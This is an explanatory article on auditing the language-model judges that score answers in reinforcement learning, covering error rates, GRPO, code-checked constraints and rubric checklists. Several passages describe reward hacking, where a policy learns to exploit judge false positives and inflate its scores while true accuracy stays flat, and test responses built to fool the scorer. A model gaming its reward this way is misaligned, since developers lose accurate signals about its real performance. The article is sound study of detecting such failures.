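# Checkable Proxies for Open-Ended Tasks in Audits of Language-Model Judges

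## What a judge audit is and why it reaches only part of training

A judge audit measures how often a language model that grades other language models' answers gets the grade wrong. Developers use such graders in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model answers prompts, receives a score for each answer, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. The model being trained is called the policy. A second language model that supplies the score, or decides whether an answer meets some criterion, is called the judge (many papers use the word "verifier"). Some scores need no judge, because a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run software against a set of tests. Anything that determines a result this way, without using a language model, is called a checker.

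### The training loop

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, set out the usual form of the loop. The policy writes several responses to one prompt. Each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the judge or checker accepts it and 0 if not. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

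$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If the judge accepts three of eight responses, the mean is 0.375, each accepted response gets an $A_i$ of about +1.29, and each rejected one gets about −0.77.

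Suppose one of the three accepted responses was wrong. It still gets +1.29. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts. The policy's next responses will therefore lean towards the mistake as much as towards the two good answers. Nobody can detect this from the reward alone, so somebody has to check the judge from outside the loop.

### An audit, step by step

The auditor mixes tasks with known correct results in with the ordinary ones, under the same instructions and settings, so that the judge treats them all alike. The known results are kept out of the judge's prompt. The policy answers the tasks, the judge gives its verdicts, and a checker separately decides which answers are right. The auditor then compares the two sets of verdicts and counts the wrong answers that the judge accepted (false positives) and the right answers that it rejected (false negatives).

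Take an audit of 200 responses, of which 120 truly pass and 80 truly fail.

| | Truly passes | Truly fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge credits | 114 | 12 | 126 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 68 | 74 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge rejects 6 of the 120 good responses, a false-negative rate of 5%, and accepts 12 of the 80 bad ones, a false-positive rate of 15%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on evaluating models with imperfect judges, estimates a judge's error rates from the same kinds of counts on a small set of labelled examples, then uses those rates to correct for the judge's mistakes.

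Comparing the judge's overall pass rate with the true one is easier, but it can mislead badly. Here the judge passes 63% of responses and the true rate is 60%, so the judge looks nearly perfect despite getting 18 verdicts wrong, because the 6 wrongful rejections offset half of the 12 wrongful credits. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives the gap between the two pass rates as the share of failing responses times the false-positive rate, minus the share of passing responses times the false-negative rate. In the example that is 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03.

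The share of undeserved credits also depends on the mix of good and bad responses. If both error rates stay the same but only 40 of the 200 responses truly pass, the judge credits 38 good responses and 24 bad ones. Nearly four in ten of its credits are then undeserved, compared with fewer than one in ten before.

Another reason to keep the two errors separate is that false positives do more damage than random errors when they follow a pattern. If a judge errs at random, the training signal is multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates (0.80 in the example), at least in versions of the algorithm that subtract the mean and skip the division. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that such errors mostly slow learning. But if false positives follow a pattern, the policy can learn to produce that pattern. The measured reward then rises without the improvement it was supposed to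 track, which researchers call reward hacking.

A single audit at the start of training is therefore not enough. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that the policy gradually produces responses unlike those used to build the scoring model, whose scores can then become less accurate or easier to exploit. In Zhou's experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on its own verdicts. Zhou separately checked the final answers by exact match and did not use the results in training. On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91, so an audit of the first checkpoint would have considerably understated how often the judge later passed wrong answers.

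Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to hold its accuracy down, which made the gap between judged and true accuracy after training much larger. When the models could reason step by step, the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. The direction of the drift is still a good reason to repeat the audit. Gupta and Joshi found that almost every published error rate for judges and checkers comes from a fixed set of outputs, and they ask researchers to report both rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

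An audit is also only as accurate as its known results. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares text will treat them as different. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the reference. If the judge correctly accepts "0.5" but the checker rejects it, the audit wrongly counts the judge's verdict as a false positive.

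### Where the known results run out

Mathematics and programming suit this procedure because someone can specify the required result before the policy responds. There may be many ways to solve an equation, but the checker only has to look at the final answer. A program may take any form as long as it passes the tests.

An essay has no final answer to compare with a reference. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains a model to give feedback on essays, rejects a single pass-or-fail rule even for the feedback, because its quality has several dimensions. A plan may depend on events that have not happened yet, and whether advice is good can depend on who receives it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists other qualities that programs can check only partially, if at all: the coherence of a long text, the quality of a rationale,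 and whether a refusal was appropriate. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on the further training of frontier models, gives professional drafting and transactional work as further examples of work that is hard to check.

Human experts could supply the missing results, and the *Thomson* developers calibrate their rewards against expert preferences. But it is impractical to repeat the expert review every time they change a judge's instructions, rubric or underlying model. Between reviews, they run an easier check of whether score differences between responses are larger than the judge's own random variation. This catches a judge whose scores are mostly noise but misses one that is consistently wrong.

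Another substitute is a reference panel, a group of stronger judges whose joint verdict is used for comparison. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with a panel of three frontier models on medical and scientific questions. On the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, credited something the panel's majority rejected in 10.3% of all its verdicts, and rejected something the majority credited in 6.8%. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 4.8% and 3.2%. Because these are shares of all verdicts, the false-positive and false-negative rates as defined above would be higher. The researchers kept the panel out of training and consulted it every 25 training iterations, so their method is in outline a judge audit. They say that the panel is not ground truth. Judges can share a mistake, and in Zhou's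 experiment a panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only when all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. Those models were much smaller than the ones on the medical panel, but any panel can reveal only the errors on which its members differ from the judge.

How much of training a checker cannot reach depends on what the developers train for. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists all the prompts for two versions: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which does not. The prompts divide as follows when grouped by how the developers score a response.

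| Kind of task | What decides the reward | Think prompts | Instruct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Code compares the answer with a reference | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) |
| Programming | Code runs tests | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) |
| Precise instructions | Code checks each requirement | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) |
| General chat | A judge gives a score from 0 to 1 | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) |
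| Total | | 104,869 | 171,950 |

The audit's coverage is the share of tasks with an independent result. Across all tasks, it is about 80% for Think and 71% for Instruct, but the tasks with an independent result are all scored by code. The judge scores only the general chat in the fourth row, and coverage of its verdicts is much lower. Some chat prompts come with a reference answer, such as exam questions answered by subject experts. The developers don't describe any reference answers for the conversations drawn from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots. These conversations make up a third of the chat prompts for Think and somewhat more for Instruct.

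*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model from the company StepFun, describes a division similar to Olmo 3's. Rule-based checkers score logic, instruction following and code, while a model compares pairs of responses on tasks the report classes as non-verifiable. This is a sensible way to build a reward, since a developer with a reliable checker has little reason to use a judge. However, it is awkward for the auditor, who can give the chat judge mathematics problems and count its errors, but would only learn how well it judges mathematics, which nobody intended to use it for.

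What the auditor needs is tasks that resemble the judge's real work and still have a known result. A task or criterion of this kind, standing in for an open-ended one, is a checkable proxy, and there are three main ways to make them:

- Designers can add a constraint to an open-ended prompt, such as a word limit, that code can check whatever the rest of the response is like.
- They can break the assessment of a response into a rubric, a checklist written for that prompt, and include objective items that code, a reference answer or near-unanimous experts can settle.
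- They can plant a fact or an error in open-ended material, so that they know in advance what a correct verdict on it would be.

### Rewarding a policy and auditing a judge

Most research on these constructions aimed to produce a better reward. A checkable result can serve as the reward directly, with the checker's score used to update the policy. An audit keeps that result out of training and uses it only to show where the judge went wrong. Zhou used an exact-match check to audit the judge in the main experiment, and made it the reward in place of the judge in a control run. In the control run, true accuracy rose slightly, by 0.03, and the inflation of the judge's verdicts disappeared.

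Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same score, so the Olmo 3 developers discarded prompts that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. An auditor might well keep those prompts if other tasks supply enough failures, because measuring false negatives requires correct responses.

Training can also work when many of the rewards are wrong. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi report, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. An answer key with 40% of its entries flipped would be useless for an audit.

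So a training result does not establish how accurate the judge was. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this on medical and scientific questions by changing the judge's verdict from true-or-false to a rating from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, but the judge's verdicts became less accurate in all four settings where the researchers measured them. The researchers attribute the better policies to ratings separating responses that a true-or-false verdict treats as equal, which gives the training algorithm more information. The accuracy figures rely on the majority vote of three stronger models, which has the weakness that any panel has. Zhang and colleagues also observe that earlier work on open-ended tasks focused on the trained policy's performance and largely neglected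 the quality of the judgments.

Researchers design this material with reward in mind. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) says a rubric should draw on expert guidance, cover many dimensions of quality, give more weight to what matters more, and consist of items that a person or an automated judge can assess one at a time. These requirements are reasonable for a reward, but they don't include the one property an audit must have, which is that someone can establish the right verdict on an item without a judge.

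The two uses can overlap when developers feed audit results back into training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does this with a small model trained to replace digits in a sequence, using a faulty checker that scores only the last two digits. Ordinary training raised the reward while correctness fell. A correction based on an audit of every accepted response brought correctness to 97.2%, and auditing only a quarter of them brought it to 95.2%. Because the policy also learns from the audit results, measuring the accuracy of the scoring afterwards requires new tasks that were not used in the correction.

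If an auditor builds good proxies, keeps them out of training, and measures a false-positive rate of 15%, that rate describes the judge's performance on the proxies. A judge's error rate can vary a lot between kinds of task. *OSReward* (2026) found this for judges that decide from screenshots whether an AI agent has completed a computer task. False positives made up 88% of the errors and clustered in long tasks and in applications where success is hard to verify. The false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 past 16 steps. If open-ended work differs from its proxies in a similar way, a judge could do well on every constraint, checklist item and planted error and still be unreliable on the essays, plans and advice it actually judges. Does a judge's accuracy on proxies predict its accuracy on the tasks they replace?

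## Adding constraints that code can check

Auditors can add a constraint such as a word limit to almost any prompt, including WildChat conversations like those that Olmo 3's developers left for the judge to score.

### Building a constrained prompt

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that draws on 25 constraint templates. Later constraint sets follow much the same steps:

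1. The designer takes an ordinary prompt, such as a request for advice or a summary.
2. A program picks one or more templates from a list. A template is a requirement with a blank in it, such as "Answer with at most N words" or "The word W should appear N times".
3. The program fills in the blanks, so that N becomes 150, for example.
4. The designer throws out combinations that clash, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words.
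5. Each constraint gets a short function that reads the response and returns pass or fail.

Finding prompts with clashing instructions takes the most care. For IFEval, Zhou and colleagues showed a language model a few examples and had it pick out illogical prompts. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts, because a policy might otherwise do well only on one familiar wording. Finally, they read and edited every prompt by hand.

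Checking by hand is practical for 541 prompts but not for a training set. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, typically generated 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts and kept a dictionary of conflicting constraints. The dictionary covers conflicts between two constraints, but a constraint can also conflict with the task. For example, a requirement about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. It is possible to write a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, but the summary will probably be bad.

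IFBench, a test set by Pyatkin and colleagues, has 300 prompts that combine unreleased WildChat requests with 58 new constraints. The researchers had people check that each prompt and constraint were compatible. They took some constraints from users' accounts of what they had tried with chatbots and wrote others to cover basic skills, keeping only those that a Python function could check. The constraints involve counting, ratios, words, sentences, formatting and copying, plus a custom group. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French.

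IFBench uses new constraints because models had overfit to those in IFEval. By 2025 some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while leading models scored below 50% on IFBench. A separate set of 29 constraints, IFTrain, is meant for training, so that models don't train on the ones in IFBench.

An auditor should also prefer unseen constraints, because false positives can be measured only on failures. If the policy meets 90% of the constraints, 200 verdicts will include only 20 failures. A judge with a false-positive rate of 15% would wrongly credit about three of them. With so few failures, the auditor could not distinguish that judge from one with a rate of 5% or 25%.

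Changing the values in a template's blanks is an easier way to get new material. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues drew sentence limits between 20 and 40 for training and between 1 and 20 for testing. Policies trained this way scored consistently lower than policies trained on the test range, so a template used in training is still somewhat new to the policy when its values fall outside the training range.

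### Strict and loose checking

Zhou and colleagues admit that code can check very few instructions correctly in every case. Their example is an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the policy puts asterisks around the sentence to make it bold, a program that checks for that exact ending will reject an email that any reader would accept.

They therefore score each response in two ways. The strict score applies the checking function to the response as it stands. The loose score applies it to eight versions of the response and accepts the response if any version passes:

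$$\text{loose}(r, c) = \text{strict}(T_1(r), c) \lor \dots \lor \text{strict}(T_8(r), c)$$

Here $r$ is the response, $c$ is the constraint and each $T$ is a way of editing the response. The three basic edits are removing asterisks, deleting the first line (in case it is like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line (in case it is like "Hope it helps"). Applying every combination of these edits, including none, gives the eight versions. IFBench also reports strict and loose scores.

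Loose scoring also produces errors. A response over the word limit may pass after the program deletes a line, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

The choice between strict and loose scoring hardly affects a comparison between policies, but it matters far more in an audit. GPT-4 met 83.6% of IFEval's constraints under strict scoring and 85.4% under loose scoring. Strict scoring therefore counted 16.4% of the constraints as failures, and loose scoring turned about one in nine of those failures into passes. If all of these were true passes, a perfect judge would pass them too, and an auditor using the strict results would report its false-positive rate as 11%.

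### Setting the difficulty

The obvious way to get more failures is to add constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues gave five models prompts with up to five constraints each, and the models met every constraint in 6% to 26% of cases. Of the prompts where the models met every constraint, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five.

But the number of constraints is a crude measure of difficulty. As Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, point out, it doesn't reflect how hard the particular constraints are, and it can't identify prompts that are impossible because their constraints conflict. They measure difficulty by having a model attempt the prompt. The algorithm starts from an ordinary instruction, adds constraints together with their checks, and samples a group of responses. It then calculates the pass rate, the share of responses that pass every check:

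$$P = \frac{\text{responses that pass every check}}{\text{responses sampled}}$$

The algorithm keeps the prompt if $\tau_{\text{low}} < P \le \tau_{\text{high}}$, where the designer chooses both limits. If $P$ is too high, the algorithm adds more constraints. If $P$ is too low, it builds a new version from scratch, since the prompt may be too hard or contradictory. After a fixed number of rounds, it drops that instruction.

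Suppose the limits are 0.25 and 0.75 and the model writes eight responses each time. With only a 150-word limit, all eight pass, so the algorithm adds a ban on commas. Five of the eight now pass, which gives a rate of 0.625, and the prompt stays. If none had passed, the algorithm would have started again without finding out why. Guo and colleagues produced 3,625 training prompts with this loop. (Their framework also includes a check on whether the response does what the user wanted, and trap prompts that reveal shortcuts, both of which deal with problems that training creates.)

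An auditor can borrow the loop with a few changes. Guo and colleagues use scripts to check requirements such as length and format, but use a language model to check others, such as writing style and coherence. In an audit, only the scripted checks should count towards the pass rate. Otherwise, errors by a language-model judge would affect which prompts are chosen to test such judges.

The policy in training should attempt the prompts, because a prompt that splits one model's responses evenly between passes and failures may be trivial for another. The auditor needs to set the limits for single constraints as well as for whole prompts. If the policy meets each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently, it meets all three 51% of the time. Whole responses then split almost evenly, but only one in five of the judge's verdicts on single constraints would be on a constraint that the response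 failed to meet.

### Constraints on one part of a document

IFEval and IFBench check each constraint against the whole response. This is awkward for long documents, where a user may want one section in French and a table in another. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scoped constraints", each attached to one section of an outline and checked against that section alone.

One of their tasks is to write a three-section document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, with separate requirements for each section. The history section must contain the word "tournament" at least three times, be in German, trace the event's origins and discuss its significance. Code checks the first two requirements, and a judge assesses the other two.

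To build such a task, a program picks a bare outline and a topic from Wikipedia, and a language model turns the outline into headings for that topic. Separate generators then propose constraints of each type, and the program samples from them. The designer controls the sampling, and so can change the number of constraints per section, which Goldstein and colleagues call density, while keeping the topic and outline the same. The 784 tasks have up to 80 constraints each.

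Scoping lets an auditor get dozens of code-checked results from one long document, whereas an IFEval prompt supplies one to three. It also allows an error that shorter tasks can't produce. Suppose the history section must use "tournament" more than once, but the word appears once there and five times elsewhere. Code that reads only the history section will reject the document, while a judge that looks at the whole document may pass it. A judge that makes this mistake may also confuse one section with another when it assesses a long report, a task closer to its real work than counting words.

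Code has to find the right section before it can check a constraint. If the policy renames a heading, the checker may read the wrong text or nothing. A language model decides the judged requirements, so their results are not an independent check on the judge being audited. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge, Gemma-4-31b, with human annotators and got an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. That may be good enough for a benchmark, but an auditor should use only the constraints that code decides.

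### Using the constraints to audit a judge

In the simplest version of the audit, the judge receives the prompt, the response and the list of constraints, and marks each constraint as met or not met. The code then supplies the correct verdicts.

Take the prompt "How should I prepare for my first job interview?" with three constraints: use at most 40 words, include the word "practice" at least twice, and finish with the exact phrase "Good luck!" Suppose the policy writes:

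> Read about the company and write down two questions to ask. Practice your answers aloud, then practice again with a friend. Choose your clothes the night before, check the route, and plan to arrive ten minutes early. If you feel nervous, breathe slowly.
>
> **Good luck!**

The judge decides that the response meets all three constraints. The response actually has 45 words.

| Constraint | Judge | Strict code | Loose code | Correct verdict |
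|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 40 words | Met | Fail | Pass | Not met |
| "practice" at least twice | Met | Pass | Pass | Met |
| Ends with "Good luck!" | Met | Fail | Pass | Met |

The judge has made one false positive, but strict scoring gives it two and loose scoring gives it none. The strict checker rejects the ending because of the asterisks that make it bold. The loose checker accepts the length because one of its edits deletes the first line, which here is the whole first paragraph, and leaves only two words.

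The auditor can avoid both errors by choosing edits that suit the constraint. The program can ignore asterisks when looking for a phrase, but it should not delete lines when counting words. It also helps to read the cases where the judge and the code disagree, since the code will be wrong in some of them.

A judge may not assess constraints one by one in training. Olmo 3's chat judge, for example, gives one score to the whole response. Asking it a yes-or-no question about each constraint measures whether it can detect a broken constraint when told to look for one. To test whether it also does so when it scores responses as it does in training, the auditor has to leave the judge's instructions unchanged and check whether responses that break a constraint get lower scores than similar responses that don't.

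### How accurate judges are on single constraints

Three benchmarks indicate how often judges correctly decide whether a response meets a constraint. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, and Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, ask judges this directly. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, come closer to a judge's ordinary work. They present four responses to a prompt with one constraint, and the judge has to prefer the only response that meets it.

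| | Lee and colleagues | Canaverde and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the labels come from | People | Models told to meet or break the constraint, with some answers checked by hand | Code, with a manual check of response quality |
| What the judge decides | Yes, partial or no for each constraint | Whether the response meets the constraint | Which of four responses is best |
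| Size | 653 constraints | 500 pairs of constraint and task | 160 prompts |
| Judges' accuracy | 77.0% to 85.8% | 91.5% to 94.9% | 35.0% to 66.3% among the leading judges |
| Accuracy without reading the responses | 85.0% (always "yes") | 50% | 25% |

Canaverde and colleagues report the highest figures. They had Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each write one answer that followed a constraint and one that broke it, then asked four other models to judge the answers. The judges recognised 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but only 84.9% to 91.1% of the answers that were meant to comply. On these figures, false negatives are far more common than false positives.

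There are several reasons to expect worse results in training. Answers written to break a constraint are probably easier to catch than answers in which a model tried to meet it and narrowly failed. Canaverde and colleagues had already removed constraints on which judges often disagreed, and three of the four judges they tested had helped decide which to remove. But some of the apparent false negatives may be correct rejections. If GPT-5.2 tried to write exactly 100 words and wrote 104, the judge was right to reject the answer and the label was wrong. Code could have settled such cases, but none of the labels came from code.

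Even these error rates add up when a prompt has several constraints. GPT-OSS-120B judged 93.6% of the answers correctly. If its errors are independent, it will get all three verdicts right on only 82% of prompts with three constraints.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge in the study by Lee and colleagues, scored 85.8%, only slightly more than the 85.0% a judge would score by always answering "yes". That baseline is high because human annotators found that the responses, written by the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fully met 555 of the 653 constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched on scored 82.8%, below the baseline, but was better than Gemini at telling the three labels apart. Its F1, averaged over the labels with equal weight, was 0.64, compared with 0.60 for Gemini and about 0.31 for always answering "yes".

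Most judges labeled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial". This leniency is the opposite of the strictness that Canaverde and colleagues found. I expect the leniency to be more relevant to training, because the policy's failures will often be near misses of this kind.

Only about a quarter of the type labels on these constraints are for required words, counts or formats, which code can usually check. The rest are for content, factual accuracy, style and the like, so the overall accuracy does not estimate how well judges do on constraints like IFEval's.

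Lee and colleagues also measured how often a judge's verdicts change. Over five runs on the same material, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict on 2.9% of the constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 35.4%. Reordering or reformatting the judge's prompt changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. An auditor who runs the judge only once will mistake some of this instability for a fixed tendency to err.

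The benchmark from Malik and colleagues is the only one of the three whose constraint labels come from code. They took real users' prompts, added constraints from IFBench's list, and used the checking functions to find one response that passed and three that failed. They also confirmed by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the passing response worse in other ways, so a judge could not reasonably prefer a failing response for its quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 61.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4 41.9%. The best result, 66.3%, came from a much smaller model that Skywork had trained to score responses. With 160 prompts, the margin of error is about 7 or 8 percentage points.

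Choosing one response from four is harder than giving a single verdict, which accounts for part of the gap between these figures and the others. A judge that was right about each response 80% of the time, chose at random among those it marked as compliant, and guessed if it marked none would choose correctly about 62% of the time, roughly Gemini's score. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4's score corresponds to being right about each response about 66% of the time. These judges are older than the ones in the 2026 studies, and some of their errors may come from giving the constraint too little weight rather than from missing violations.

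### Counting errors and contrived constraints

A judge may do badly on these tests because it can't count. Language models read text in chunks that often span several letters, so counting letters or words is harder for them than it looks. Such a judge might still be good at spotting weak arguments, so its errors on word limits would be poor evidence of how well it judges essays.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested how well a version of the open model Tülu 3 writes to constraints. It met 94% of IFEval's formatting constraints but only 45% of IFBench's counting constraints and 7% of its constraints on the choice and arrangement of words. This is indirect evidence about judges, because writing to a constraint is a different task from checking one, but a model that can't keep count as it writes may well have trouble counting afterwards.

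Lee and colleagues, however, found that for several judges, rewording the prompt or response changed verdicts on whether a response was faithful to its source more than it changed verdicts on surface checks. Miscounting is therefore unlikely to explain most of the instability, although a judge can also miscount the same way every time, which would not show up as instability.

In the results from Malik and colleagues, judges that were better at checking constraints were not always better at spotting other faults. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 37.2% on constraints but 95.4% at choosing an on-topic response over three off-topic ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on constraints but scored lower on the topic test, at 80.5%. A low constraint score is therefore weak evidence that a judge will miss an irrelevant answer.

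An auditor can test the counting explanation by adding a code-generated word count to the judge's prompt for half of the responses. If the errors disappear, the judge was miscounting. If the judge still credits a 45-word response when the prompt gives the limit as 40 and the count as 45, the problem is leniency or inattention, which could easily affect its verdicts on essays as well. It also makes sense to report counting constraints separately from those that only require the judge to detect something, such as a missing keyword or the wrong language.

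People may never ask for some of these things. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints may seem "unnatural or contrived" because they used only those that code can check. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of IFEval, citing its rule on how many words should be in capitals.

When constraints are more natural, code can check fewer of them. Canaverde and colleagues extracted 1,446 constraints from real conversations, including a ban on pronouns, which code can check fairly well, and a demand that every response be snarky, which it can't. Purpura and colleagues wrote 21 constraints for business writing, such as keeping sentences to 25 words, using given keywords and replying in a set data format. They check 13 of these with code, but one of the 13 requires positive and empowering language, which code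 checks much less reliably than sentence length. The eight they don't check with code include backing up every claim and avoiding contradictions, which are much closer to what a judge of open-ended work has to assess.

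## Rubric checklists with objective items

A rubric can combine requirements that code can check, such as word limits, with ones it can't, such as backing up every claim. The designer gives each item a weight, and the response is judged item by item instead of by a single overall opinion.

### Turning one score into a weighted list

In a simple rubric, a response either meets an item or doesn't. With $K$ items, the score is

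$$S = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with ten items doesn't earn more reward than a prompt with three.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a healthy adult with back pain. How should I take paracetamol? Use at most 100 words." The policy answers:

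> Take one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Leave a gap between doses. Don't take other products that contain paracetamol, such as many cold remedies, at the same time. If the pain hasn't eased after a few days, speak to a pharmacist.

A designer might break the assessment into six items, with weights that reflect how much each one matters:

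| Item | Weight | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has at most 100 words | 1 | Code | Met |
| Gives the maximum in 24 hours as eight 500 mg tablets (4 g) | 5 | Reference answer (UK patient leaflet) | Met |
| Gives the minimum gap between doses as four hours | 3 | Reference answer (UK patient leaflet) | Not met |
| Warns against taking other products that contain paracetamol | 4 | Expert agreement | Met |
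| Says to get medical help after an overdose, even without symptoms | 4 | Expert agreement | Not met |
| Sounds reassuring | 3 | Opinion only | Disputed |

The response earns 10 of the 20 possible points on the first five items. The sixth item raises the score from 0.50 to 0.65 if the response sounds reassuring, but nobody can establish whether it does. An audit of this rubric would therefore cover only the first five items, which carry 85% of the weight.

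### What makes an item objective

The designer might first have drafted a single dosing item, "Gives safe and appropriate dosing advice." Two careful readers could disagree about whether the response meets it, because the response says to leave a gap between doses but not how long. One reader might think "up to four times a day" implies sensible spacing, while another might want a number. The two dosing items in the table remove this disagreement because each covers one claim, requires the response to state it outright, and gives the correct value with its source.

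Splitting the claims matters because a response can get the maximum dose right and the gap wrong, and the verdict on a combined item would then depend on how a reader weighs the two. The items also ask for explicit content, because a knowledgeable judge could otherwise fill in what the response left out.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write rubrics for questions about images and let code check only a value taken from the response, such as a time, an expression or a position in the image. They rule out turning a complex claim into a true-or-false question for code, such as whether the response correctly describes a man's hat and his position beside a bicycle. A language model could do all the judging by answering "true", and code would then confirm only that the answer was "true". An auditor who counted such an item as code-checked would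 be comparing one language-model judge with another.

Code can't easily check whether a response warns against other products, because there are many ways to say so. The auditor needs experts for items like this. Experts wrote the rubrics for some benchmarks, including HealthBench, which tests models on health questions, but other experts may still disagree about whether a response meets an item that one expert wrote. The auditor should have several experts mark the same responses separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and keep the items on which nearly all of them agree. However, items that experts find clear are probably easier for judges too, so the judge's error rate on them may understate its error rate on items that experts disagree about.

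### Sending each item to code or to a judge

Several training systems already separate checkable items from the rest. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides the constraints in a prompt into hard ones (length, format and keywords), which code checks, and soft ones (everything else), which a judge assesses. The code score is 1 if the response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. The judge scores the soft constraints together in the same way, and the reward is the average of the two scores. A response that meets all the hard constraints therefore gets 0.5 whether it breaks one soft constraint or five. This is enough for a reward, but an auditor who wants to know which constraints the judge misreads has to ask the judge about each one separately.

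Peng and colleagues first tested the division on pairs of responses in which one followed the instructions better, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B as the judge. Their test set, IFBench, shares its name with a different test set from Pyatkin and colleagues.

| What does the checking | Correct when only hard constraints separate the pair | Correct when only soft constraints separate the pair | Overall |
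|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for hard, judge for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Ties presumably count as errors, which would explain why so many figures are below the 50% expected from guessing. The judge did particularly badly on keywords and length. But the code, which a language model had written for each constraint, was also far from perfect on hard constraints. When Peng and colleagues read through the simple scripts they had generated for training, they found almost no errors. An auditor should also read through such scripts before treating their verdicts as correct.

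They also trained policies with parts of the system removed. When the judge checked everything, the policy's IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. With code alone, it fell to 74.7%, probably because about 78% of the training constraints were soft and so went unrewarded. On CFBench, which has a wider range of constraints, the policy did slightly better when training ignored the hard constraints (73.0%, against 72.0% for the full system). The benefit of splitting the checks between code and the judge depends on the test, and none of these scores directly measures the judge's accuracy.

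In Yu and colleagues' system, some checklist items have a tag that names the code used to check them. For each tagged item, a language model called the extractor finds the relevant value in the response, and the code compares it with the correct value, which the extractor never sees. A judge scores the untagged items, giving no credit, half credit or full credit.

To test this, they took 1,000 ordinary responses and wrote 1,000 faulty ones, 250 of each of four kinds. One kind worked through the problem without choosing a final answer, although the correct answer might appear along the way. The other three kinds were irrelevant responses, plausible but wrong responses, and responses designed to fool the scoring model.

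| | Code checks extracted values | Same, but the extractor sees the correct value | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary responses | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| False positives: no final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| False positives: irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| False positives: plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| False positives: designed to fool | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

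Removing the code makes no visible difference on ordinary responses, but it raises false positives by up to 3.6 percentage points on faulty ones. Letting the extractor see the correct value is as harmful as removing the code, probably because the extractor sometimes copies that value instead of finding it in the response. The differences are modest, but a policy in training can repeat any fault that earns credit.

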